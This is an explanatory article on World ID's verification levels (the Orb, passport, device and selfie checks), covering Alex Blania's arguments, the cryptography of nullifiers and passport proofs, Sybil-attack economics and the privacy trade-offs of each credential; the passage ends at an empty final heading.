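# World ID beyond the Orb: Alex Blania on passport, phone and face verification

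## Why Blania wants more than one level of verification

World ID is a credential system that lets people prove to a website or app that they are human without revealing who they are. Its strictest check also proves that a person has enrolled only once. Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID, also builds the Orb, a device roughly the size of a football that photographs a person's face and irises. Alex Blania, its chief executive, co-founded the company with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who chairs the company. The project, originally called Worldcoin and now called World, gives people who enroll some of its cryptocurrency, WLD.

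An Orb scan is the strongest evidence World ID accepts. The early documentation also listed a weaker kind, and the company has since added others: a check on the phone itself, a passport and, in April 2026, a selfie. Blania explained the reasoning for having several levels in Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025), an hour-long interview for a cryptocurrency podcast.

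### Credentials, proofs and nullifiers

The system exists to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person or program poses as many people. World's own token, WLD, is an obvious target. At the time of the interview, a new user got about $50 worth of it for an Orb scan, so anyone able to enroll a thousand times would have collected about $50,000. Blania said that more than half of the people who enrolled came for such incentives. He also said that one of his biggest worries two years earlier had been that a successful launch would amount to a "multi-billion dollar bug bounty" on untested hardware.

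A credential is a signed statement about a person, such as "verified at an Orb" or "holds a valid passport", which the person keeps on their phone. Dock's *Inside World ID* (2026), a summary of a public discussion with Ajay Patel, head of World ID at Tools for Humanity, describes the roles involved. An issuer creates and signs the credential. An authenticator, a wallet-like app the user controls, stores it and produces proofs from it. The relying party is the website or app that requests a proof and decides how to act on it.

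Blania described the steps for the Orb credential to Bankless roughly as follows. The Orb takes pictures in visible and infrared light, and software on the device checks that a live person is present. The Orb then computes an iris code, a string of data representing the iris pattern, and splits it into pieces that go to several separate organizations. These organizations run a multi-party computation, which lets them jointly compare the new code with all earlier ones although none of them holds a whole code. If nothing matches, the person is new, and a public key from their phone is added to a Merkle tree, a data structure that makes it easy to prove that an entry is on a long list.

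To use the credential, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Here, the relying party learns that the phone holds the private key for one of the public keys in the tree, but not which one.

That alone would let one person sign up repeatedly, because a proof doesn't show who it came from. A nullifier prevents this. It is a one-way code that World ID defines for developers as unique to a combination of user, app and action. Suppose a ticket seller allows one presale ticket per person. A buyer who comes back for a second ticket produces the same nullifier, so the seller refuses. At a different shop the same buyer produces a different code, so the two shops cannot match their records.

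### Blania's argument

The hosts asked Blania what a platform could use in place of World ID. He answered that the most promising alternative was a passport with a readable chip, and that World ID already accepted one, so that platforms could take on more users without sending them all to an Orb. Whatever the company believes will work as a proof of human, he said, it will build and integrate. "We're not like Orb maxis or anything." (A "maxi", in cryptocurrency slang, is someone who thinks only one product in the field is worth having.)

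In the same answer, however, Blania said that for a system that has to reach everyone and keep working as AI grows more powerful, "the Orb is actually the only way to get there". He then qualified this by adding "or something that looks a lot like that", and mentioned competitors raising money for palm and face hardware. So he treats the weaker credentials as a way to bring in users now, and does not expect the system to rely on them in the long run.

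Blania's main reason is uniqueness. A phone's face unlock checks a person against a single stored record, which is a one-to-one comparison. To give each person only one account, a service needs a one-to-many comparison, against everyone who has enrolled. Blania says that faces and fingerprints cannot support this among very large numbers of people, that palm veins might, and that irises do. Government documents could also show uniqueness, but he called their privacy implications "conceptually really, really bad", especially for social networks where people want to speak anonymously. In the Dock discussion, Patel adds that large populations have no formal ID, and that biometrics is the only widely available method that does not depend on a state having issued one. He also says the company makes hardware because it wanted a trusted camera that signs its output and is harder to compromise.

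The other reason is AI, which Blania expects to drive "way north of 99%" of what happens on the internet. He expects most of this activity to be welcome, but he worries about social networks. He pointed to an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers used AI to change people's minds on a Reddit forum, tailoring replies to what each person had said before. He expects such accounts to build a reputation over months until nobody can tell them from people. As evidence that the Orb can withstand attack, he said that many people had tried to fool it, without "any kind of meaningful breaches". He added that the network limits how many people a single Orb can enroll and monitors Orbs for odd behavior. This is the company's own account, from July 2025, and it covers attackers with the tools of that time.

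The weaker levels of verification do not meet the definition of proof of human that Blania has given elsewhere. Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Blania*, a collection of notes on Blania's interviews, reports that he told the a16z Show that proof of human requires each person to have only one account and to keep ownership of it permanently. A phone check does not establish this, since a person can own two phones.

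Blania's colleagues have made most of the public case for the selfie level. Blania was due to present it with Altman in April 2026 but was in hospital, so Tiago Sada, the chief product officer, took his place. Daniel Shorr, chief of staff to the CEO, introduced the new check. He conceded that it is less robust than the Orb, but said that "not every use case today requires the gold standard of Orb assurance" (quoted in Computerworld, *World ID expands its 'proof of human' vision for the AI era*, 2026). This fits what Blania told Bankless, though Shorr emphasized what relying parties need, while Blania emphasized getting to scale.

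### How far the Orb reaches

In the interview, Blania returned most often to the problem of scale. The company had about 200 Orbs in the United States, which he said made it "pretty hard to verify yourself right now". It had delayed launching there because Altman's involvement made it cautious about the financial regulator's stance under the previous administration. In July 2025, manufacturing limited the number of Orbs. Blania expected more devices from the end of September, and he then expected the limit to be deployment, which meant making deals with retail chains to put Orbs in their stores. He wanted anyone, anywhere, to be able to verify within five minutes. Of the 30 million people with an account in the company's app, 14 million had been to an Orb. Asked to grade the company, he gave its hardware engineering an A and its operations a B to C.

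Enrollment has grown since, though no faster than before. World had 2.6 million Orb-verified users in December 2023 and about 14 million in July 2025, a gain of some 600,000 a month. By April 2026 it had 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios, in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. That is a gain of a bit over 400,000 a month, but Blania also said "13, 14 million" in the interview, and if the July 2025 total was 13 million, the two rates are about equal. In June, Fortune (2026) still put the number at nearly 18 million. Blania has said the network would reach critical scale at roughly 100 million users. The company eventually aims to verify everyone on Earth and has so far reached about one person in 450.

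How much people use their credentials is less clear. Two reports of the same April event give 150 million and 450 million uses.

The company has meanwhile tried to bring the Orb closer to people. Sada told Axios in April that most residents of San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of one. He also promised San Francisco a service that brings the Orb to customers, after a pilot in Argentina. In October 2026 World announced that Zoom and several financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting World ID. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll employees. The World ID app became available in more than 150 countries in the same month. New users in countries without an Orb can download the app, but they can get only the weaker credentials there.

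Regulators also limit the Orb's reach. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* listed Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that had banned World or taken enforcement action against it. Computerworld adds Indonesia. IAPP's *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology* (2025) mentions fines and demands that the company delete the data it had collected. Blania had told Bankless nine months before Biometric Update published its list that such cases had ended well or soon would.

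### How the levels have changed

*Proof of Personhood*, an early page of Worldcoin's documentation, calls proof of personhood a spectrum and offers two points on it, a phone credential and the Orb, with a face check planned. World ID 2.0 came out in December 2023 with three levels, which Biometric Update described in *Worldcoin adds face biometrics, major consumer platforms in digital ID upgrade*. The top level, Orb+, adds a selfie that ties the user to their Orb enrollment. World ID's *Verification Levels* lists the labels for the levels. In December 2024 the company added a passport credential for people who "may not be close to an Orb", as quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option*. Later documentation includes two document levels. The April 2026 ranking comes from Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie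 biometrics*.

| Period | Levels, weakest first, with the company's label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early documentation | Phone (weak); face (medium, "coming soon"); Orb (strongest) | Worldcoin |
| From December 2023 | Device (medium); Orb (strong); Orb+ (very strong, "coming soon" in the documentation) | Biometric Update; World ID |
| After documents joined the list | Device (medium); document (high); secure document, such as a passport with a chip (high); Orb (strong); Orb+ (very strong, "coming soon") | World ID |
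| April 2026 | Selfie Check (lowest); official ID (medium); Orb, under the name "Human" (high) | Biometric Update |

By October 2026 the company had renamed its verification levels again. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) lists Proof of Human, which still requires an Orb; Proof of Presence, which needs only a short check on the phone; and Proof of Attributes, which uses government credentials to confirm facts such as a person's age or nationality. These names describe what each proof is for and no longer rank the proofs.

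The order has stayed the same, with phones at the bottom, documents in the middle and the Orb above both, but the labels have changed. The early phone credential checked that both the device and the phone number were unique. Its successor dropped the phone number check, yet its label rose from weak to medium. The documentation describes the newer credential as more scalable, easier to use and better for privacy, but not as harder to fake. Passports with a chip fell from high to medium, partly because the scale changed. In the earlier five-level list, "high" was below "strong". That list also gave documents the same label whether or not they had a verified chip. A relying party should therefore read the labels as the company's own rankings, since they don't give a measured fraud rate or the price of a fake.

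### Choosing a credential

The relying party decides which credentials to accept. As a rule of thumb, the early documentation suggests choosing the weakest credential for which each additional fake identity in a Sybil attack costs the attacker more than it brings in. Weaker credentials lock out fewer real users.

The documentation gives the example of a promotion worth $250, for which a phone credential is a bad choice because faking one is profitable. A phone credential is enough for an action worth a few cents. The documentation gives no figures for *c*, the cost of faking a credential, but if a fake phone credential cost $2, an attacker could spend $2,000 on a thousand of them and take $250,000 from the promotion. The same thousand fakes would bring in $50 from an action worth five cents, a loss of $1,950.

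The table shows how the attacker's profit or loss on each fake identity would change if AI made forgery cheaper. It also includes a $1 coupon as a middle case.

| Cost of one fake | $250 promotion | $1 coupon | 5-cent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | +$248.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.95 |
| $0.20 | +$249.80 | +$0.80 | −$0.15 |
| $0.02 | +$249.98 | +$0.98 | +$0.03 |

If faking a phone-based check costs 20 cents, the coupon needs a stronger credential. At two cents, even the five-cent action does. The promotion already needed one at the original price. Blania's long-run claim can be read as a forecast that AI will push the price of faking phone-based checks towards zero while fooling an Orb stays expensive. If he is right, more and more services will have to require stronger credentials. Doing so will help them less if a second Orb enrollment also becomes cheaper, or if people sell their credentials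 cheaply, which is the problem Face Auth is meant to address.

A service that applies the rule on its own can also underestimate *b*. Nullifiers differ between apps, so a fake identity that collects its five cents at one service can collect them again at every other service that accepts the same credential. If each fake costs $2, the attack is profitable with forty-one such services, even though each has followed the rule correctly. The services can't notice this because the privacy protection prevents them from comparing customers.

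Later documentation is more direct. It recommends the Orb wherever users get a financial incentive, such as a sign-up bonus, and suggests that a device check may be enough for a social media app or for a service with many users in places without Orbs. The advice about social media seems inconsistent with Blania's fear that AI accounts will do the most harm on social networks. The rule works less well for attempts to manipulate opinion, because the attacker's gain isn't measured in dollars.

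A service can admit everyone and still treat Orb-verified users better. Blania expects this to be the usual pattern at first, with verified users getting a human badge and a higher place in the comments. In TechRadar's *'The face thing is probably going to break'*, Sada gave the example of Tinder, which gives verified humans five extra boosts to make their profiles more visible and leaves the service unchanged for everyone else. World has also varied its own rewards by type of verification. In December 2024 it paid about 26 WLD, then worth about $91, for adding a passport, and about twice that for an Orb scan.

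### Doubts about uniqueness and about the Orb

Kim Hamilton Duffy, a former executive director of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, disputes how often anyone needs the Orb's proof that each user is a unique human. In the discussion with Patel, she argued that the type of proof should depend on the setting. A bank or a health service may have good reason to ask for government ID. According to Dock's summary, a social network or online community may need to know that its members are human, but not necessarily that each is a unique human, and sometimes simple bot deterrence is enough.

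Patel agreed with Duffy that services ask for too much, and that a service that needs a user's age should ask only for that. But he described the missing piece of the internet as a way to prove that one is a *unique* human. Whether a service needs that proof depends largely on whether its problem is automation itself or the volume of accounts. If a check shows only that some human was present, one willing person can pass it a hundred times and hand the accounts to software. Farms that run hundreds of phones came up in the discussion. Requiring uniqueness limits how many accounts each person can get. A small forum with active moderators may never face mass account creation, and in that case Duffy has the stronger argument. Two months later, Shorr said that not every use needs Orb-level assurance, which grants much of what Duffy asked for.

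In July 2025, *World's latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny Orb*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, suggested that World was drifting away from the Orb and would eventually fit its technology into an ordinary phone. It cited the passport credential, a pilot of face checks for video calls, and the Orb Mini, a new device shaped much like a smartphone. The evidence is mixed. The passport credential works without an Orb, but the same article notes that the person answering a video-call check must already have an Orb-verified World ID. Fifteen months later, Proof of Human still required an Orb visit.

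TechRadar asked Sada why Face ID is good enough for banking apps but not for World ID. He said Face ID is "really good for authentication, but not for verification", meaning that it can recognize a returning user but cannot establish that a new one is real. He added that a determined attacker could beat it with AI or a mask, and that as AI improves "the face thing is probably going to break". His argument supports the Orb but somewhat weakens the case for Selfie Check, which the company launched that same month and which also relies on scanning a face with a phone camera.

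## How the passport credential works and what it leaves open

A passport chip contains data about the holder that a government has already signed, whereas a phone face check has to establish from camera images whether a face is real. Blania considers such chips the most promising alternative to the Orb, yet he told Bankless that using government IDs for social networks would be a "horrible outcome" for anonymity. How far that objection holds depends on World's technical choices.

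### From the chip to the credential

An electronic passport contains a chip that a phone can read over NFC, a short-range radio link. The chip stores its contents in numbered groups, with nationality, date of birth and similar details in one group and the photograph in another. The issuing state signs these contents, so if someone changes one digit of the birth date, the signature no longer matches. *Zero-knowledge proofs of identity using electronic passports*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, lists two checks: that the signature matches the data, and that the signing key belongs to a recognized state.

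According to Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company checks that the passport is valid, confirms that the user's face matches the passport photograph, and stores the data on the user's phone.

World also has to stop people from enrolling twice with the same document. Blania suggested using the state's signature for this. The signature is a long number that differs between passports, so it works like a serial number that the holder cannot alter. World's *walletkit-core 0.19.1*, a code library for apps that hold World IDs, names Tools for Humanity as the issuer of the passport credential and refers to an "NFC uniqueness service".

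The state signs the passport data, and Tools for Humanity signs a shorter statement that the holder of a particular World ID has such a passport. A website that accepts this statement relies on the company to have checked the passport properly.

Under the company's stated policy, it never has access to the personal information in the document. Its uniqueness service must still receive something that stays the same each time someone presents the same passport, or it could not recognize a repeat. A hash of the signature, which is a short code computed from it, would be enough, and nobody could read a name or birth date from it. The library does not show what the phone sends, because its function for renewing a passport credential only forwards a request that the app has put together elsewhere. The policy has an exception for research volunteers who help test the feature. Tools for Humanity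 collects their full name, passport number, date and place of birth, and picture from the chip.

### Genuine data on a copied chip

The signature check, which passport engineers call passive authentication, shows that a state issued the data but not that the data came from the original chip. A copy passes the check because it has the same contents and therefore the same valid signature. *Overview security mechanisms ePassports*, published by Inverid, a company that sells passport-reading software, describes making such copies as "trivial" with the right tools.

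Detecting a copied chip requires a different test. In active authentication, the chip holds a private key that never leaves it. The reader sends the chip a new message to sign, and a copy fails because it lacks the key. A related method, chip authentication, uses a key exchange for the same purpose. Privacy by Design, a Dutch foundation that develops identity software, notes that every passport following the international standard must support the signature check. States may leave out both tests for copies.

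World has described how it verifies the state's signature, but it does not mention a test for copied chips in its privacy policy or its passport announcements, so a relying party should not assume that World runs one.

A copy would not give its owner an extra World ID, because it carries the same signature as the original and the uniqueness service would refuse the second attempt. But the wrong person could enroll first. A hotel clerk who has read a guest's chip could try to claim the credential, and if that worked, the guest would later find the passport already in use. The face match is the main obstacle, so the protection depends partly on how well a phone can detect a fake face. Sada expects AI to defeat such checks eventually.

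### Proving one fact

Once the data is on the phone, the user can prove a single fact from it with ProveKit, World's toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs. The developer writes a small program, called a circuit, that defines what must be true. For an age check, the circuit would take the birth date and the state's signature as private inputs, and today's date and the age limit as public ones. It would confirm that the signature is valid and that the holder is old enough. The phone sends the website a proof of this result, while the private inputs stay on the phone. World Foundation's *What is ProveKit?* gives another example of a fact that can be proved this way, which is that the user owns a passport from a particular country.

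The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026) reports that World had used the toolkit in World ID through early access in April and opened it to outside developers on September 2. A spokesperson for the World Foundation, which oversees the project, said the proof can include the check of the state's signature. A website can then rely on that signature directly, without having to trust Tools for Humanity about what the passport contains.

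In April 2026, World's credential format was not ready for proofs of individual facts about the holder. World's developer documentation, *Struct Credential*, reserves room for 16 claims, such as a date of birth, but marks them as "not in use in the Proofs yet". By September, ProveKit could prove specific attributes from the document data on the phone, according to The Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones*. So World ID can now prove individual facts, possibly without using the reserved fields.

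The proofs are fast enough for everyday use. Unchained's *World opens ProveKit to developers, letting phones prove age without sharing IDs* gives World's own benchmarks: two to three seconds on an iPhone SE 3, a budget model from 2022, and under 30 seconds on a low-end Android phone. Because the phone computes the whole proof, no server needs to see the passport. Earlier in the week of the launch, journalist Brian Krebs described a dark web shop offering over 153 million scanned North American driver's licenses, which seem to have leaked from an identity verification company's files. Proofs made on the phone would remove the need for that kind of archive, but only for documents with a signed chip, which an ordinary American driver's license doesn't have.

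In May 2026, the security firm Least Authority completed an audit of a Tools for Humanity "ZK Prover" whose description matches ProveKit. An audit of the proof software does not assess how the uniqueness service handles passports.

ProveKit's basic proof is also designed to withstand quantum computers, but an optional wrapper that makes proofs cheap to check on a blockchain is not. The passport is more vulnerable, since states generally sign passports with RSA or elliptic-curve methods, which a large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a machine could forge the state's signature and then produce a valid proof about it.

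Age checks are the clearest use. Biometric Update's *World positions World App as a ZKP-based age verification solution* reports that the website receives only a yes or a no, and that World does not receive the personal information either. A website can still learn more by asking repeatedly. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify someone's age among a hundred possibilities, and a site that asked a teenager every day whether they were 18 would learn their birthday when the answer changed to yes. The app would have to limit such questions, or the user would have to notice and refuse them.

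### The pilot and its reward

World began piloting the passport credential in December 2024. The pilot was open to people with passports from Chile, Colombia, Malaysia or South Korea who were in those countries, and it at first worked only on iPhones, as Biometric Update reported. World had added Android support in the same countries by January 31, 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World expands Android support for World ID credentials*. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Credentials Extends Coverage to Latin America, Southeast Asian Countries* describes a later extension that let people add a document whether or not they had been to an Orb. The issuer code now also covers electronic identity cards and a document abbreviated "MNC", probably Japan's My Number Card.

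It is unclear how many people have added a passport. By Blania's figures from July 2025, about 16 million of the 30 million people with an account had not been to an Orb, so at most 16 million could have been relying on a passport alone. The real number was probably much lower, because few countries had the feature.

Worldcoin advises developers to require the Orb, and not just a device check, wherever users can gain money. World's own pilot seems inconsistent with that advice, because it offered a $91 token reward for adding a passport and did not require the Orb.

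A reasonable defense of the passport credential is that a second passport is much harder to get than a second phone, and that the pilot's rules kept the risk small. A dual national could collect $182 instead of $91 only by holding two of the four eligible passports, which few people do. But if World offered the same terms everywhere, every dual national with two chip passports could collect twice at no extra cost.

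### One passport is not one person

Refusing a document the second time limits each document to one enrollment, but someone with two nationalities can still enroll once with each passport. Renewals are a more common problem. A new passport has a new signature, so a service that compares only signatures will treat its holder as a new person. World's code rejects expired documents when a credential is refreshed, but people often renew early, so the old and new chips may both contain unexpired data.

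Comparing names, birth dates and nationalities would catch many renewals, but it would miss people who have changed their names and wrongly reject people who share all three details with someone else. A lifelong identity number would work better in countries that put one on the chip.

A harder problem is that states can issue passports to people who do not exist. The signature on such a passport is genuine, so checking it will not reveal the fraud. At the pilot's reward, 10,000 invented citizens would have earned $910,000, which is not much for a government, but fake accounts that pass as human may be worth more to it. Blania's main fear is AI accounts that change people's opinions on social networks. To get passport credentials for 10,000 such accounts, a state's intelligence service would need only the help of its own passport office and a way past the face match. To do the same with Orbs,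 it would have to find 10,000 people willing to be scanned, or fool the device. World could stop accepting that state's signatures, but this would also shut out the state's real citizens.

Passports also leave most people out. Biometric Update cites an estimate of 1.2 billion passport holders, about one person in seven, which supports Blania's view that passports cannot bring the network to everyone. That is still more than 60 times the number of people who have been to an Orb, which explains why passports appeal to a company trying to grow quickly.

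### Whether a state can trace its citizens

Blania told Bankless that government IDs with chips, even combined with zero-knowledge proofs, "would not get you nearly as far" on privacy as the Orb system does.

*Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications*, another post on the Ethereum forum, describes how a state could identify users of a service that blocks repeat use of a passport by publishing a hash of its signature next to the user's account address. The hash can't be reversed to find a name, but a state that has kept the signatures it issued can hash them all and look for matches. An ordinary computer could do this for 50 million passports in under a minute. The passport standard does not specify whether states should keep the signatures, so the post assumes that some do. Anyone who has copied a passport's data can trace its holder in the same way. A zero-knowledge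 proof doesn't prevent this, because a passport must produce the same hash every time for the service to block repeats.

The solution is to mix in a secret that the state does not have. The post discusses several places to keep it.

| Who holds the secret | How the code is made | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One server | The server signs the passport data, then hashes the signature | The server sees everyone's passport data |
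| One server, computing jointly with the phone | Neither side shows the other its input | The server can hand its secret to the state |
| A group of servers | A minimum number of them must take part | Enough dishonest members can trace everyone without anyone noticing |
| The passport chip | The chip signs a fixed message with its own key | Many chips have no suitable key, and some states may keep copies of the keys |

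World uses a group of servers to help generate the codes that websites see. In its published proof library, the phone combines the user's position in the registry of World IDs with the website's identifier and the action, then disguises the result and sends it to the servers. Each server applies its share of a secret key. The phone then removes the disguise to get a code that neither it nor any one server could have computed alone. Cryptographers call this a threshold oblivious pseudorandom function. Passport data is not an input, so a state with a complete archive of signatures still could not work out a citizen's code at a given website.

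The library uses software from the cryptography company TACEO, and Least Authority audited TACEO's circuits for this kind of code in January 2026. Ethereum IPTF, a group that works on privacy for institutions, points out that replacing the method's secret key changes the codes, unless the system tracks which key produced them. A website that missed the change would treat all its old users as new.

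The uniqueness service at enrollment is a separate system, and World's published code does not show whether it mixes in a secret. If it stores a plain hash of the signature, a state that obtained the list, for instance through a court order, could learn which of its citizens had enrolled. Finding their accounts would be harder, because the credential format disguises the account number differently for each type of credential, using a value that also comes from the group of servers, so an issuer cannot easily connect the passport to an account.

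A reply to the forum post recommends a similar separation between getting a credential and using it, and accepts that the state may learn who has registered. The post argues that this is hard to avoid, because a state with the same data can try to enroll and see whether the service refuses. In World's case, the state would first have to get past the face match.

Blania is right about enrollment, but he overstates how much passport and Orb credentials differ once people start using them. To a website, someone with a passport credential can be as anonymous as someone who has been to an Orb, if enough of the servers are honest. But the state may already hold a copy of the passport's signature, while it gets no copy of the iris code from the Orb. This matters most in countries where simply having a World ID could cause trouble. His concern about free speech is also partly political. If social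 networks required a passport, a government could silence a critic by canceling that person's passport, and no proof system would prevent that.

### One account for each person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a broader objection in June 2025. He argued that limiting each person to one ID carries risks even if zero-knowledge proofs hide everything else about the owner. One risk is the loss of pseudonyms. Many people keep one account under their own name and another for things they would rather not discuss in front of their employer, but they can't do this on a website that allows only one account per person. Another risk is coercion, because an official who has someone's unlocked phone can open a website, sign in with the ID and see which account appears.

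This objection applies more strongly to the Orb than to passports, because the Orb enforces uniqueness better, since a dual national has two passports but only one pair of irises. World's servers make it harder to trace people from a distance, but they don't help someone whose phone an official already has.

Websites could restore some room for pseudonyms. A nullifier depends on the person, the app and the action, so a forum could define "first account", "second account" and "third account" as three separate actions. Each person could then open three accounts, and nobody could tell from the nullifiers which accounts belonged to the same person. A bot operator with one credential could also open three, so the forum would have to decide how many accounts to allow per person.

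## Checks that need only a phone: device and selfie

About six in seven people have no passport, and many of them have no Orb nearby. Smartphones are much easier to get, so World has long offered a credential that requires nothing else. The first version relied partly on phone numbers, its successor checks only the phone itself, and the newest check uses a selfie.

### From phone numbers to devices

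To get the original phone credential, a user confirmed a phone number in World App, the company's wallet app. A phone number is weak evidence of a unique person because one person can have several numbers and a number passes easily from one person to another, according to WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, a copy of a chapter from World's white paper on proof of personhood. Email and social media accounts have the same weaknesses. CAPTCHAs don't help, because any human can solve as many as they like. As an example of what happens when money is at stake, the chapter cites PayPal, which admitted in 2022 that millions of its accounts were illegitimate.

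Privacy is World's strongest reason for dropping the phone number. Many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, so a list of phone numbers can be nearly a list of names. But most of the white paper's objections to numbers apply to phones too. The device credential also requires only a new phone for each fake identity, whereas the old credential required a new number as well.

World's documentation calls the test a "unique device check" and leaves the method to the wallet app. The check has to use something on the phone that stays the same after someone deletes and reinstalls the app, or one phone could produce any number of credentials. Tools for Humanity collects data that could serve this purpose, including the device number, operating system, carrier, memory and list of installed apps, and it uses such data partly to detect fraud. The privacy policy does not connect these details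 to the device credential.

The credential therefore proves only that a particular phone has not enrolled before. Someone with two phones can get two credentials, while a couple sharing one phone may get just one between them. A forum that allowed three accounts per credential would let someone with two phones open six.

The rise from "weak" to "medium" was at least partly a change of label, since Worldcoin rated the same device check "weak" in one version of the documentation. Worldcoin still includes the device credential in its current developer kit but, in the accompanying guide, recommends it only to developers who specifically ask for it.

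### What happens in a Selfie Check

Shorr introduced Selfie Check at the April 2026 launch of World ID 4.0 with the words "Take a selfie and 'boom, you're in'", as Computerworld reported in *World ID expands its 'proof of human' vision for the AI era*. The user takes a photo with the phone's ordinary camera, and software runs a liveness test to try to distinguish a living person from a picture, a mask or a generated face.

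The Selfie Check photo stays on the phone. According to the privacy policy, Tools for Humanity keeps "only anonymized data" from it. In the same policy, the company promises that Deep Face, its feature for video calls, processes all biometric data on the phone. It makes no such promise for Selfie Check, so some of the processing may happen on a server.

The website that asked for the check never receives the photo. Worldcoin's developer guide, *Add World ID to your app*, sets out the steps. The website's server signs a request, and World App responds with a zero-knowledge proof. The server sends this proof to World to confirm that it is valid, then stores the nullifier so that it can refuse a repeat. In the developer kit's sample code, World returns only success or failure. A website that works this way can't see how narrowly a selfie passed or set a stricter threshold.

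### Whether it compares faces

World's own descriptions are inconsistent about whether Selfie Check looks for people who have enrolled before. According to the privacy policy, the company processes the selfie "to ensure uniqueness and humanness", which implies a comparison with other users. The developer guide describes the credential as "a liveness selfie signal" that shows whether a human is in front of the camera, and it lists only the Orb as verifying a unique person. Worldcoin had earlier planned a more ambitious face credential based on a "unique and privacy-preserving face match".

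The most likely explanation is that the company compares selfies in some way but doesn't guarantee the result to websites. The name it adopted by October 2026, Proof of Presence, fits that explanation. A website should take a passed Selfie Check to mean only that a live person was probably there.

Nullifiers do not stop one person from signing up twice, because each nullifier belongs to a World ID, and the app creates each World ID from a new random number. If a user sets up a second World ID on another phone, the nullifier is different, and only a face comparison or a device check would reveal the repeat.

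A comparison would also create a privacy risk, because the company has to keep something derived from a face to recognize it later. The privacy policy explains how the system protects iris codes but does not do so for selfies. The risk is arguably greater for selfies, because photos of most people's faces are easy to find. Anyone who could search the stored data with a photo from social media could learn whether the person in it had enrolled.

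### Why faces run into trouble at scale

Blania's claim to Bankless that faces cannot support one-to-many comparison is easiest to test with numbers.

A face matcher gives two images a similarity score and declares a match if the score is high enough. Sometimes two different people score that high, which is a false match. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens in one comparison out of a million. For unlocking a phone, that is excellent, because a stranger who picks up the phone has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in. But a new user of a system with 18 million people has to be compared with all of them, and would on average match 18 by mistake. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

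1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *p* is the false-match rate and *N* is the number of people enrolled. With these figures, only about one honest newcomer in 65 million would get through.

World's white paper uses much better figures than one in a million. It puts the false-match rate for irises at one in 40 trillion. It gives no rate for faces but estimates that with billions of people enrolled, a face system would reject more than ten percent of legitimate new users even under optimal conditions. If "billions" means eight billion, a ten percent rejection rate corresponds to a false-match rate of about one in 76 billion. The table shows the chance that an honest new user would match someone else by mistake.

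| False-match rate | Against 1 person | Against 18 million | Against 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, illustrative | 1 in 1 million | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Face, implied by the white paper | 1 in 76 billion | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 10 |
| Iris, from the white paper | 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5,000 |

These figures come from a company that sells iris scanners, yet they support a narrower claim than Blania's. The white paper estimates that a face system the size of today's World network would turn away about one honest person in 4,200, a rate many services would accept. Blania's argument is strongest for a network meant to include everyone on Earth.

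In practice, faces would do worse than the middle row suggests. Phone selfies vary in lighting and angle. Relatives also look alike, especially identical twins, so false matches would be concentrated in certain families. Raising the score needed for a match would reduce false matches, but the system would then miss more people who were enrolling twice. Someone trying to enroll twice can also change their appearance, which is harder to do with an iris.

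The task is easier for a single website. If a forum with 50,000 members compared each newcomer only with its existing members, the illustrative rate of one in a million would produce a false match for about one newcomer in 20. The forum could review those cases by hand, but the comparisons would require a searchable collection of its members' faces, the kind of record World ID is meant to avoid.

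### Whether it can detect a fake face

Even if Selfie Check doesn't claim to show that a user is unique, it still has to establish that a live person is present. An attacker can show the camera something fake, such as a mask or a screen (a presentation attack), or feed the software images that never came from the camera (an injection attack). A liveness test built to catch presentation attacks may miss injection attacks.

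Injection is a particular problem on a phone that the attacker owns. WorldDAO's *World ID Implementing PoP at Scale*, another chapter of the white paper, acknowledges that on a user's phone there is no absolute assurance "that the camera input can be trusted". The passage is about Face Auth, which compares a selfie with an Orb photo, but Selfie Check also relies on the user's phone camera. The company developed the Orb to address this weakness.

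In 2024 Steven Smith, then head of protocol at Tools for Humanity, argued in a Forbes Technology Council post that selfies can't be relied on to show that someone is a real person. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin developer argues against selfie biometrics as effective proof of humanity* noted his commercial interest and questioned his evidence. Smith had cited, through another article, a May 2022 test by Sensity, a deepfake detection company. Sensity tried deepfakes on what it called ten of the most widely adopted vendors of identity checks and found most of them "severely vulnerable". But not every vendor included liveness detection by default at the time, so it is unclear how many liveness tests Sensity beat. The result is also four years old, and both the fakes and the defenses have changed since.

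Tinder is a more recent case. It has required all US users to complete its own face scan since October 2025. In April 2026, the journalist Christophe Haubursin published a video describing a way around the scan, according to Creative Collaboration's *Tinder responds to viral video about tricking facial scan* (2026). The video drew more than 1.5 million views. The case shows that a large company's mandatory check can fail in ordinary use, but not how often such checks fail, and Tinder's scan is a different product from World's.

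For a website, the most useful number would be the price of a successful fake, which depends on the cost of an attempt and the share of attempts that pass. Suppose an attempt costs one cent. If the liveness test stops 99% of fakes, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average and pays $1 for each success. If it stops 90%, the price is ten cents, and at 50% it is two cents. So even a test that stops 99% of fakes can be cheap to beat when attempts are cheap and unlimited. Limiting attempts per phone would help more than a small gain in accuracy, because the attacker would have to keep finding new phones.

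An attacker can also avoid fakes altogether by paying real people to take the selfies.

### Where a selfie is enough

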